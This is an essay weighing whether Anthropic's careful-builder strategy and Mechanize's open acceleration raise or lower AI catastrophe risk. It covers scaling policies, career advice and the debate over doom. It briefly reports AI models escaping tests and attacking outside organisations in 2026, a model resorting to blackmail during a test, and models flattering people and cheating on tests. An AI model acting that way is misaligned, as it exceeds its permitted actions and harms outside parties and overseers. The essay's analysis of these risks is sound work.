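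In his published notes, *Anthropic*, Matuschak found the essay unpersuasive because it hardly mentions anyone's incentives. The founders, investors and employees would all gain enormously from going faster, so he thought the claim that they would hold back needed a long defence. He also asked why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's published safety work.

### When a careful lab helps

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company is leading when AGI arrives. Then a careful lab enters the field. It has a 30% chance of leading, and if it leads, the chance of catastrophe is only 10%. The overall chance is now

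30% × 10% + 70% × 20% = 17%,

so the careful lab saves three percentage points. But its presence may also make everyone hurry, which leaves less time for alignment research no matter who wins. If the hurry adds two points in every outcome, the total is 19% and the world is still slightly safer with the lab. If it adds four, the total is 21% and the lab does harm, even though it is twice as safe as its rivals.

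We can also express the limit as time. If each extra year of preparation would lower the risk by two points, the lab does more harm than good once it brings AGI forward by more than 18 months. If the lab's example also makes the careless companies one point safer when they lead, that lowers the overall risk by another 0.7 points, and the lab could speed up AGI slightly more before doing net harm.

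Outsiders can estimate Anthropic's chance of leading with some confidence, because sales and model performance are visible. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. A 30% chance of leading is not absurd for such a company.

Nobody has direct evidence that Anthropic's lead would halve the risk. We can only look at how it handles weaker systems, and that record is mixed. In May 2025 it introduced stronger safeguards against people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons. In 2026 some of its models, like some of OpenAI's, took unauthorised actions against outside organisations during tests. Neither is much evidence of how Anthropic or OpenAI would handle a superintelligence.

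Anthropic's influence on its rivals is better documented, in the company's own policy documents. Past events at least provide some evidence for arguing about how Anthropic has accelerated AI development. But nobody knows how many percentage points of risk are added by losing a year of preparation, and that number can determine the result of the whole calculation.

### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind?

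In 2023, Anthropic wrote that it didn't *wish* to advance the rate of AI progress, that it *generally* kept its capabilities work to itself, and that it had held Claude back in 2022. Critics often accuse the company of promising not to push the frontier of AI capabilities and then pushing it, but these statements describe an aim, a habit and a past decision rather than a promise. A reader could easily infer that Anthropic would never release a model well ahead of the competition, but the company didn't say so there.

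Remmelt Ellen, one of Anthropic's most persistent critics, has said that this was his general impression, and he quotes no stronger promise. Another critic on LessWrong called the supposed promise evasive but conceded that it was technically not a lie.

In April 2023, a month after the essay, TechCrunch reported on a leaked investor pitch in which Anthropic said it planned to build a model ten times as capable as the best at the time and needed a billion dollars over 18 months to do so. Some of the company's supporters were upset, partly because they had to learn of the plan from a journalist. Later that year Anthropic released a model that could take in about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times as much as ChatGPT. In October 2024 it was the first to release an agent that could operate a computer for its user, though the agent worked poorly. Ellen grants that none of these was a major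 advance, that one could argue Anthropic had kept its word, and that the company had been less reckless than OpenAI.

Staying near the frontier was always part of Anthropic's plan. *The Checklist*, a safety plan from inside the company, lists "not missing the boat on capabilities" among the tasks of the preparatory period. It warns that Anthropic could lose the ability to do its safety work if it ran short of computing power or missed an important new method. Someone who accepts the need for frontier models can hardly object to this. But by this reasoning, almost any work on capabilities can count as preparation for safety work, and there is no obvious point at which the company should stop trying to advance them.

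Whether Anthropic broke a promise affects how much people should trust it, but a company can speed up AI development even if it keeps all its promises.

### The founders as "moderate accelerationists"

In September 2025, Ellen made the broader charge that Anthropic's founders had acted as "moderate accelerationists" from the beginning. Most of his evidence concerns what they did at OpenAI. Amodei co-led the team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. According to the journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, he argued that because larger models were dangerous, OpenAI should build them as fast as possible and then delay their release, which would give it a lead it could use to make them safe. Some colleagues wanted to scale up gradually, but Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer at once, when a few dozen was still a lot.

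The team then published what it had learned. Most of Anthropic's founders co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws, and several worked on the GPT-3 paper. Ellen asks why anyone who wanted to keep competitors from hurrying would share their methods with them. The plan to delay release also failed. OpenAI soon made GPT-3 a commercial product, and Amodei reportedly felt that Altman had misled him.

One defence is that somebody else would have done the same thing soon after. Hao's reporting gives some reason to doubt this. Jeff Dean, who led research at Google, wanted to pool the company's computing power for one giant model, but its leaders did not agree until ChatGPT alarmed them. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised a billion dollars for such an ill-defined goal. But Dean's proposal shows that the idea had powerful supporters elsewhere, and DeepMind put more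 resources into language models after GPT-3 appeared. This suggests that the founders sped up scaling but did not make it possible. Ellen guesses that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later.

Another defence is that going slowly then would have been dangerous later. If researchers had held back while chips kept improving, a later developer could have used the accumulated hardware all at once, and AI would have advanced too suddenly for anyone to adapt. This is called an overhang. Paul Christiano, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, thought in hindsight that the effect was real, and guessed that it outweighed the extra direct work safety researchers would have done if AI had moved more slowly in the preceding five years. Ellen replies that the hurry also increased the supply of hardware it was supposed to use up, because when OpenAI bought more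 computing power, Microsoft built more data centres and Nvidia made more chips. The reply is strong, because much of the later growth in chip production was a response to the AI boom.

By 2021 GPT-3 was public, and Anthropic's founders could not withdraw the papers they had published at OpenAI. Someone who judges by results whether Anthropic should exist should therefore count only the acceleration it added after that, which was probably smaller than what came before. But the founders' record at OpenAI matters for how far to trust their claim that they can keep Anthropic's acceleration small. They had already tried to build a lead and use it for safety, and the lead mostly drew in more competitors.

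### Dropping the pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules that tied safeguards to its models' capabilities. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company had to protect it better against misuse and theft. Anthropic called the sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and left the strictest ones largely undefined until it knew more. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

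The policy was the most reassuring thing the company had done for people who doubted its founding argument, because it named circumstances in which the company would put safety before the race. Several writers still objected at the time. Oliver Habryka, who helps to run LessWrong, complained that the policy's name implied that a company could scale responsibly and should continue by default. Christiano supported such policies because they made a pause more likely, but he said that they would not remove the risk and that the public should demand more than companies would volunteer.

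Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Alongside the new text, Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds had turned out to be much vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported to find out gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

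Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped, and US policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, some of the stricter safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which concluded that protecting a model from theft by the most capable foreign intelligence services was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined the policy's higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined its purpose.

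The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaces some hard requirements with a published roadmap of safety goals, and Anthropic grades its own progress. The company also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, which outside experts must review in certain circumstances. It explained its motive more bluntly in a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, which cited "heightened competition" and weak regulation and confirmed that the company would no longer keep its commitment to pause.

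Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected people to be upset by the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast", but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. In earlier versions, the company had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credited the old policy with some real achievements, including modestly stronger safeguards. But he complained that Anthropic had already changed requirements when they became inconvenient and was now replacing hard commitments with arguments it found reasonable.

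Karnofsky is right about the text, but his point means the original pledge was worth less than many people thought. Outsiders wanted to know what Anthropic would do if safety required a pause and its rivals kept going, and a pledge that lapses when rivals keep going doesn't cover that case.

The invented lab shows why such a pledge was always hard to reconcile with the founding argument. If that lab stops alone, its chance of leading drops towards zero and the three points it was saving disappear, but the hurry it has already caused remains. So a company that believes the argument should almost never stop alone, unless its own next model is more dangerous than whatever its rivals would build. The new policy comes close to this position. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* (2026) quotes its warning that one developer pausing while others carry on "could result in a world that is less safe".

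That reasoning leaves out how others might react to a pause. If one of the leading companies stopped and published its evidence, governments might act and rivals might feel less pressure to hurry. Nobody knows how likely this is, but Anthropic hoped for a similar effect in 2023, when it thought reaching a dangerous threshold might let it persuade others to act. In summer 2026, after its models had broken out of their tests, the company paused some of its training, though no pledge required it to.

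The policy influenced other companies and governments. Within months of the first version, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and laws in California and New York now require frontier developers to publish theirs. This is the strongest evidence for the race to the top, but a company can copy a framework without becoming willing to stop development. The laws, as Anthropic describes them, require developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, which is much less than Anthropic originally pledged.

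### Taking a job at a lab

Anthropic could not have grown as it did without engineers who shared its founders' fears about AI. Many of them took advice from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helps people choose careers that do good and lists vacancies at the frontier labs on its job board. Its *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) concludes that "it's complicated".

The nonprofit thinks that jobs in alignment, information security and safety policy may be among the most valuable anywhere. People in these jobs can use better models and work with decision-makers. But it warns that most other jobs at these companies mainly speed up the arrival of powerful AI, and it endorses a rule of thumb against taking them. The rule has exceptions, since some acceleration may reduce an overhang, and helping an unusually responsible company may be worth having less time before powerful AI arrives.

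Another defence of taking such a job is that somebody else will do it if you don't. 80,000 Hours rejects this. A company that offers you a job probably thinks you will do it better than the next candidate, so if the work is harmful, you will do more harm. The labs also hire quickly and pay well, which suggests they are short of talent. And many people think it wrong to do harmful work even if it will be done anyway. The first reply also limits how much good a safety researcher can claim, since the next candidate would have done much of the same work.

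Remmelt Ellen argues in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (Ellen, 2024) that even the safety jobs do harm. He thinks safety researchers cannot invent ways to contain AI systems as fast as their colleagues make them more complex. The researchers' findings help make products more useful, and what they learn about dangerous capabilities can inspire others to build them. Managers under competitive pressure can move safety researchers to other work, and long hours among highly paid colleagues impair their judgement. A serious safety team also helps a company recruit idealists, win over politicians and reassure customers.

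If Ellen is right that safety methods can never catch up, alignment research is hopeless outside the labs too, so his claim is no reason to do the research elsewhere. His other points do apply specifically to the labs. The usual example of a safety method that became a product feature is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they like. Christiano and Amodei helped develop it as alignment research, and it later helped make chatbots useful enough to sell. Anthropic says it was real safety research and that later safety methods depend on it, which can be true even though it also became a product feature.

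Benjamin, a staff member at 80,000 Hours, replied to Ellen that working at a lab could be the best step for some readers, even in a job unrelated to safety. Ellen, who had asked for a warning beside each listing, answered that many people would click on a vacancy without reading the cautious article. Ellen also wanted the community to act together, because if every organisation that worries about AI stopped recommending the labs, outsiders would see that these organisations no longer trusted the labs. An individual applicant could not achieve this by staying away.

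Another commenter defended joining, arguing that beliefs spread within an organisation and that a company where some staff keep saying "this will kill us all if we're not really careful" will end up more careful than one where nobody says it. The commenter thought even capabilities jobs were probably worth taking, because colleagues find an engineer who worries about extinction harder to dismiss than a safety specialist who does. Ellen's worry about judgement applies here, because thousands of colleagues have more opportunity to change a newcomer's mind than the newcomer has to change theirs.

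80,000 Hours has moved partly towards Ellen's view. Its 2023 advice, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, said the top labs seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety". *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (Koehler 2024) explained that events over the following year had made the organisation more concerned. 80,000 Hours also narrowed its OpenAI listings after a wave of safety staff left the company. By November 2026 its job board listed 39 jobs at Anthropic and 28 each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and said it included only safety, policy and security roles at these companies.

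Meanwhile 80,000 Hours had begun to steer more people towards AI in general. Its *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced that the board would stop listing senior and mid-career jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. The board's manager thought it quite plausible that AI would transform the world within five years, and called this an "all-hands-on-deck situation". Shorter timelines make a safety researcher's help more urgent, but they also make any acceleration of AI more harmful, so they do not by themselves favour jobs at the labs over those at the government institutes and nonprofits on the same board.

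Suppose that, in the invented example, an engineer raises the careful lab's chance of leading from 30% to 30.1%. This lowers the overall risk by 0.01 percentage points, which in a world of eight billion people saves 800,000 lives in expectation. If her work also hastens AGI enough to add 0.02 points of risk, the net effect is 800,000 more deaths in expectation. She cannot measure whether it does, so she has to rely on her judgement of the company and her particular role. This is why people who agree about the danger give each other such different advice.

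### "Selling out" and the fear of shortening timelines

These disagreements become personal when the people involved are friends. In one discussion among effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, one writer asked the others not to criticise members who "sell out". The writer thought it fair to tell a friend that a safety job at a lab would be ineffective or accidentally harmful, but unfair to assume from the employer's name that the friend was a "capabilities person", since anyone in such a job had probably already weighed the obvious objections. The writer was much less forgiving of engineers who chose capabilities work when they had other options.

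One reply was that companies can easily put "safety" in the title of a job that mainly makes them money, and that many people who take these jobs have not thought the matter through. Critics can't judge this without looking at the work, so they have to ask about it before condemning anyone. The reply also exposes a problem with the plea, because if it is fair to tell people that their work may be doing harm, then the plea allows criticism and only asks critics to be more polite.

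A post on LessWrong went further and argued that fear of shortening timelines does more damage than the shortening. The author said this fear leads people to refuse to join or found leading companies, avoid becoming prestigious AI researchers, and keep useful results to themselves, so the companies go ahead with staff who don't worry. The author blamed this partly on psychology, saying that people dread making things worse more than they value making them better, and believe vague stories about doing harm more readily than equally vague stories about doing good. The author thought they would do better to drop the thought "I'm worried this will advance timelines" and ask only how to make AI less risky.

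The best reply accepted most of these drawbacks but rejected the remedy. If less time makes catastrophe more likely, then any assessment of a job's benefits and harms has to include its effect on timelines. The acceleration may be tiny and the gain in safety large, or the reverse. The commenter recommended that people who join a lab to promote safety keep checking whether they are really doing so, and whether colleagues are persuading them with arguments or only with social pressure. This is good advice, but hard to follow. Another commenter described a friend at OpenAI who had thought carefully and concluded that the work was good for alignment. A few months after leaving, the friend was aghast at the concerns that had once seemed easy to dismiss.

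Money makes the checking even harder. 80,000 Hours warns that high pay at the labs, which often rises with tenure, can keep people there after they think they should leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI also used financial pressure to make departing employees promise not to criticise it.

Investors face a similar problem. People who worried about AI safety supplied Anthropic's early money, when the company might have struggled to raise it elsewhere. They could hope that owning part of the company would help keep it careful. But a company at the frontier soon needs more money than they can supply, and Anthropic later raised $8 billion from Amazon. Its founders had created a trust that would elect most of the board and protect the company's mission. Critics complain that the trustees chose executives known for building large businesses, such as Reed Hastings of Netflix. An early investor who is no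 longer needed has little influence left, and a large financial interest in believing that the company is doing good. So the case for funding a careful lab depends on what the investor can secure before richer investors arrive.

In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found a fast increase in jobs in selling and marketing AI. This fits Ellen's prediction that commercial work would grow, though a company can expand its sales team without shrinking its safety team.

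### Jacob Coxon and his colleagues

Coxon's resignation in September 2026 began the public dispute within Anthropic. He knew the careful-builder argument and thought his colleagues sincerely believed it. Nolan quotes him asking the researchers who had stayed whether they should keep working quietly because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to demand different conditions.

Another senior employee, Samuel Marks, shared the concern of Evan Hubinger, the alignment lead who put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to oversee AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that senior staff tended to be more worried than junior ones. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He also wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that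 could "nudge" them towards better behaviour.

These admissions raise doubts about Anthropic's own account of its purpose. In 2023 the founders said that they would sound the alarm if alignment proved practically impossible, and that in a slightly better case they might support a halt while research continued. Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan yet and was not clearly on track to find one, though he didn't say that alignment was impossible. This fits both the middle possibility, in which the company should keep working, and the worst, in which it should help everyone to stop. The founders advised acting as if they might be in the worst case until the evidence ruled it out, and Hubinger's post suggests that nobody has ruled it out.

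Nolan reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI hope more powerful models will work out how to make later ones safe. If that works, having no plan today is less alarming. But this hope also gives the companies another reason to build more powerful models before they have a plan.

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (Newport, 2026), Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, accuses Anthropic of building what its own staff believe to be a weapon of mass destruction and of having no interest in stopping. He doesn't share their belief, because he doubts that agents based on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He considers the models' abilities too limited and uneven for that. But he thinks that people who do believe it should stop.

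Newport also argues that the danger comes mostly from one kind of agent. An agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and then carries it out. Millions of programmers use such agents safely. He thinks the trouble in summer 2026 came from agents that had hacking tools and few restrictions and ran for days without supervision. He says Anthropic and OpenAI could stop making this kind more powerful with almost no effect on their revenue. He gives no figures for this, and both companies want agents that can do long tasks without supervision. But if he is right, a company could support itself by selling ordinary products without joining the most dangerous part of the race. Anthropic could then defend joining that part only by arguing that its safety research requires it.

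Newport's accusation goes beyond the posts he quotes, since neither Hubinger nor Marks says that he has no interest in stopping. Hubinger's 10% is his estimate of the danger from AI as a whole. The careful-builder argument depends on whether that danger would be higher or lower without Anthropic, which the estimate doesn't cover. But Newport's main objection is that a private company is exposing people to a risk it believes is enormous, and that objection applies even if Anthropic lowers the total risk.

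The argument also doesn't settle whether Coxon was right to leave. If every worried researcher resigned, Anthropic would lose the people who make it more careful than its competitors, but if none did, its leaders could assume that worried staff would put up with anything. Hubinger's admission mattered because he still led alignment research at the company, and he made it in reply to a colleague who had just left.

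## Mechanize: accelerating openly

In April 2025 three researchers from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures and forecasts AI progress, launched Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work as fast as possible. Its founders, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, reject the usual arguments for expecting catastrophe and think that delay does great harm. They therefore hardly need the defence that Anthropic's founders give for building AI, which is that somebody less careful would otherwise do it.

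They knew those arguments well. Epoch had taken money from donors who worry about AI risk, and had looked for funds and staff on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many such people write. Any new AI start-up would have annoyed the forum's readers, but some of them also felt that they had paid for this one.

### What the company sells

Developers train AI agents partly by reinforcement learning. An agent attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. This requires many tasks that resemble real work, and reliable ways to score them. Mechanize makes both by building simulated workplaces where an agent practises an employee's work. At the launch, the founders said that existing models were unreliable and couldn't carry out long plans "without going off the rails".

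Mechanize was never going to build AGI itself, so it affects the danger only through its customers, by making their models more capable or making the customers hurry. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that the company called its potential market "absurdly large", since employers worldwide pay about $60 trillion a year in wages. Besiroglu said the company would start with white-collar jobs, which can be automated without robots.

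Barnett described the company as a bet that most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary work rather than from "geniuses in a data center". One commenter on the forum found this reassuring, because economically useful AI worried them much less than the geniuses did. Another doubted that anyone could automate the whole economy without also speeding up the race to superhuman AI researchers. The company's later history supports the second commenter's doubt, since by 2026 it was concentrating on software engineering, the kind of work AI companies most need done to build their next models.

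Mechanize's investors include former GitHub head Nat Friedman, Patrick Collison of Stripe and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Early in 2026 the company said it had raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, according to Infobae's *Google negocia un acuerdo de USD 1.500 millones con Mechanize* (2026). By August, Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion to hire some of the staff and license the technology, hoping to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic in programming. Mechanize then had about 35 people (Dina, *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, 2026). Google had completed the hiring deal by 12 September, and Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed him at Google DeepMind from August, according to 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026).

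### "You are a traitor"

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, answered Besiroglu's announcement with "How could you?" and "You are a traitor." Dyos also quotes an X user who thought the launch nearly confirmed that Epoch's research had been contributing to frontier capabilities work. Epoch wished the founders luck.

Barnett denied on the forum that he had ever taken money meant for slowing AI and used it to speed AI up. He wrote that Mechanize had separate funding and did not plan on "meaningfully" using benchmarks or data from his earlier jobs. One critic said that "meaningfully" left a lot of room to use them anyway. Barnett replied that it was cult-like for people to treat an accusation as credible without any evidence and after he had denied it. He later conceded that the term "cult-like" may have done more to inflame the discussion than to clarify it.

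A person can betray a cause only if they belonged to it or let others believe they did. One defender pointed out that Barnett had been arguing publicly and at length against slowing AI for at least two and a half years. Some critics thought Besiroglu bore more responsibility because he co-founded Epoch and helped decide how it presented itself, but none of them identified a promise he had broken.

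The donors have a better complaint than Elmore's. In February 2023 Epoch was raising money to last until September 2025. Jaime Sevilla, its director, says that he started it to gather evidence about AI and its risks and became more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. A commenter asked whether the donors would have funded Epoch for so long if they had known. The commenter argued that a progressive campaign group that drifts to the centre shouldn't spend the progressives' money on its new views. But Epoch's donors were paying for data and forecasts, and they got them. Sevilla noted that some of the best-known forecasts of fast and dangerous AI progress relied on Epoch's work.

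Another critic was concerned about future grants. Funders who want honest forecasts have to support people who disagree with them, but Mechanize makes such support look likely to end up subsidising capabilities work. If funders respond by supporting only people who share their fears, their forecasts will be less useful. I think this would be the most lasting damage, though the funders would be partly responsible for it.

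Barnett had called his position a "measured, academic disagreement". A commenter replied that philosophers may argue that existence is bad, but the police still arrest serial killers. The comparison is exaggerated, but founding a company does differ from publishing a view, because other people have to live with the results. Whether those results are bad depends on whether the founders' arguments are right, and most of the accusers didn't discuss those arguments.

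### Can anyone test the case for doom?

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) opens with the line "Our critics tell us that our work will destroy the world." It treats the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares as the closest thing to a standard statement of the critics' case. The book's central claim is that AIs trained by anything like present methods will have strange preferences and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

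The founders' main objection is that this theory makes no predictions about the AI systems we can examine now. They argue that millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, and hardly anyone catches it planning to kill people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because the companies trained the models to be friendly. Barnett and his co-founders answer that anyone's friendliness could be dismissed this way. A colleague who brings biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone, they say, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

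Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence for their theory of alien motives, including a model that resorted to blackmail in a test and a chatbot, xAI's Grok, that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues say these failings are human ones, and so count against the theory. They also reject the book's comparison between training and evolution. Evolution can shape a mind only through its genes, which contain nothing the animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think training is more like raising a child, and children mostly absorb the values around them.

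S.K., who answered the essay almost paragraph by paragraph on LessWrong, made the most important reply. S.K. argued that no existing model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model with terrible goals would gain nothing by trying. Its good behaviour now is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if it could win. S.K. was also unconvinced by the point about human failings, because Germans with ordinary human drives carried out a genocide. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed that the word "alien" is a distraction and argued that one superintelligent person with selfish preferences would be dangerous enough.

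The biscuit analogy fails for a related reason. We trust the colleague because we know a great deal about people, including how rarely they poison each other and how often poisoners get caught. Nobody has a similar record for machines that could defeat everyone.

The founders also argue that engineers can make AI safe the way they made cars and aeroplanes safe, by releasing versions and fixing what goes wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares say this fails at the point where an AI becomes able to kill everyone, because the methods must then work on the first try. The founders doubt there will be such a point. They say Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but too weak to conquer the world, and that AIs will be in a similar position for a while, during which people can notice and correct problems.

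This is a good argument if the middle stage is long and misbehavior becomes visible during it, but it is no easier to test than the claim it replaces. Nobody can check in advance that a method that worked on every weaker system will work on the first one that could win. The founders are right that this makes extreme confidence in doom unreasonable, but it makes confidence in safety unreasonable too. As one commenter on the forum said, the absence of a danger in present systems doesn't refute an argument that a future system would have it.

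Later events give some support to both sides. The founders wrote that the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and cheating on tests. In summer 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outside organisations during tests, so by the founders' own standard such attacks now count among the most plausible risks. But the companies noticed and paused some training, which is roughly the process of correction the founders had described.

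### The longtermist case for delay

Barnett has also argued with people who think that even a small risk justifies delay. Many of them are longtermists, who hold that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most. They argue that civilisation might last for billions of years and spread through the galaxy, so extinction would destroy far more than the lives of people now alive, while a delay would lose almost nothing by comparison. One commenter put the loss from a year's delay at one part in ten billion of the resources that civilisation could eventually use.

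On that figure, a year's pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing the whole future by more than one in ten billion. For the eight billion people alive today, a reduction that small would save less than one life in expectation, while tens of millions would die of ordinary causes during the year. The longtermist case for a pause therefore holds even on a low estimate of the danger, as long as delay reduces it slightly.

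Barnett replies that the argument works for asteroids but not for AI. A large enough asteroid would leave nobody to build a civilisation, whereas AIs that replaced humanity would presumably build their own, and if they were conscious, their lives might be worth as much as ours. Someone who cares impartially about all sentient beings can't simply assume that an AI future would be worth less. Barnett suspects that most longtermists do assume this, out of an unexamined preference for their own species. He compares AIs replacing humanity to each human generation dying and leaving the world to the next.

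He says extinction would be a devastating tragedy for everyone who died, himself included. He denies only that it would also wipe out nearly all the value of the future.

One commenter said Barnett had shifted the burden of proof by giving no evidence for a large claim, that an AI civilisation would be about as good as a human one. Barnett replied that our ignorance is symmetrical, since such a civilisation could be much better or much worse than ours, and that we should suspend judgement. One critic objected that AIs probably won't care about the things we care about, so the universe would be worse "by our lights". Barnett asked whose lights the critic meant, since people also disagree with one another. He suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" to see how the argument sounds.

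That is a fair question about values, but suspending judgement doesn't support his conclusion. Another commenter accepted all his premises, including that AIs matter as much as people, and still saw a reason to pause. Some kinds of AI mind would make better successors than others, perhaps because they are more cooperative or better at keeping the peace. If nobody knows which kind we are about to create, and we can't undo it, we should find out first. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI civilisation has a 50% chance of being wonderful and a 50% chance of being worthless. If a year of study raised the first figure to 51%, it would add a hundredth of the whole future's value, while the delay would lose one ten-billionth. This reason to pause becomes stronger the less we know about what AIs will be like.

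Barnett objected that a rule of postponing large changes to learn more would have delayed the Industrial Revolution. A commenter replied that caution might have been right then too, given what people knew in advance, except that they couldn't have done much with the extra years. Today, researchers who study how AI systems acquire their goals would have plenty of work to do during a delay.

Barnett's argument is stronger against people who care about humanity in particular but present this as impartial concern for all. There may be fewer of them than he thinks. In a survey of effective altruists, those who rated AI risk a top priority were more likely to agree than disagree that most of the future's expected value lies in digital or other non-biological minds. Others admit that they favour humanity. One told Barnett he was happy to value a human civilisation above an AI one that had killed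 everybody. He said he needed no further argument for this, and I don't see why he would.

### What delay costs people now alive

The founders' case is stronger on what philosophers call a person-affecting view, which counts only the people who exist now or will exist whatever we decide. AI able to threaten humanity could probably also transform medicine, and everyone who dies before it arrives will miss the new treatments. Sevilla admitted to a "selfish" version of this reason for supporting faster AI, writing that for some of his older relatives it could matter a great deal whether explosive growth comes in ten years or in twenty.

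Barnett thinks that hurrying is the sensible personal choice for someone who puts the risk of extinction below about 15%, and that delay becomes rational if the risk is high, such as above 50%. But the size of the risk is the wrong thing to look at. What matters is how much of it a delay would remove. About 60 million people die each year, which is 0.75% of the eight billion alive. Even if AGI put an end to death on the day it arrived, a year's delay would save more of these lives than it cost so long as it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10%, and thinks a year of research would bring it down to 8%, should want the year. (Nick Bostrom has since worked out a much fuller calculation of the best launch date.)

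Nobody knows how many points a year of research would gain. An optimist like Barnett can reasonably think the number is below 0.75, particularly if he expects engineers to learn mostly from releasing systems. On this view, the founders could be right to hurry, because hurrying could save people their critics also want to save.

They also need the benefits to reach those people. Besiroglu told TechCrunch that wages would rise because people would be more valuable in roles that AI cannot perform, but his company aims to leave no such roles. He fell back on the point that people also live on rents, dividends and welfare. Most people own little, so they would depend on welfare. In *Water Above the Ocean*, another believer in technological determinism replies that a government which doesn't need its citizens' work has less reason to treat them well, and that it would be unwise to count on the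 kindness of rulers. A commenter on the forum made a similar argument about the AIs, that trading with people is more profitable than robbing them only while their labour is worth something.

Mechanize's founders think there will be so much wealth that even a small share would make everyone rich. That may be true, but who gets a share is a political question, and it will be easier to settle while most people can still go on strike.

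### Is full automation inevitable?

The founders' boldest argument is that "the future course of civilization has already been fixed," at least to a first approximation (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025, *The future of AI is already written*). If they are right, much of this dispute is pointless. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which will reach the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

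As evidence, Mechanize's founders say that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, often in two places at once. In 1886 an American and a Frenchman independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a telephone patent on the same day that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for a nearly identical design. After ten thousand years apart, the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, currency, bureaucracies and street grids. They estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later.

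Some societies have refused technologies, and Mechanize's founders explain these cases by whether a substitute existed. The United States could turn away from nuclear power because it had coal and gas. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, so many countries built them. Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery and America's controls on encryption both failed. The founders argue that AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that only helps them, so somebody will build it, and any country that refuses will fall behind.

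These examples show that the world can usually do without any particular inventor. Without Bell, we would have had Gray's telephone. They don't show that the world can't act together, because nobody was trying to stop the telephone. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, grants that humanity coordinates poorly now, but thinks it is becoming more capable of deliberate choice and could in time choose which technologies to develop. A critic at the Cosmos Institute calls the founders' doctrine "technocalvinism" and considers it closer to faith than to a law of history. Even the nuclear case is mixed, since only nine countries have the bomb and several others that could have built it decided not to.

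The founders admit that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but argue that it proves little, because only about one generation has passed since it became feasible and clones would take decades to give anyone an advantage. The second point is good, since AI gives an advantage immediately. But many people who want to slow AI would be delighted to delay it by one generation.

The founders treat the outcome as inevitable but not its timing. They say that barriers "will only delay the inevitable", and that the only real choice is whether to hasten the change or wait for others to start it. This distinction avoids an apparent contradiction in their argument, because Mechanize couldn't claim credit for bringing the cures sooner if nobody could change what happens. The essay closes by inviting software engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable".

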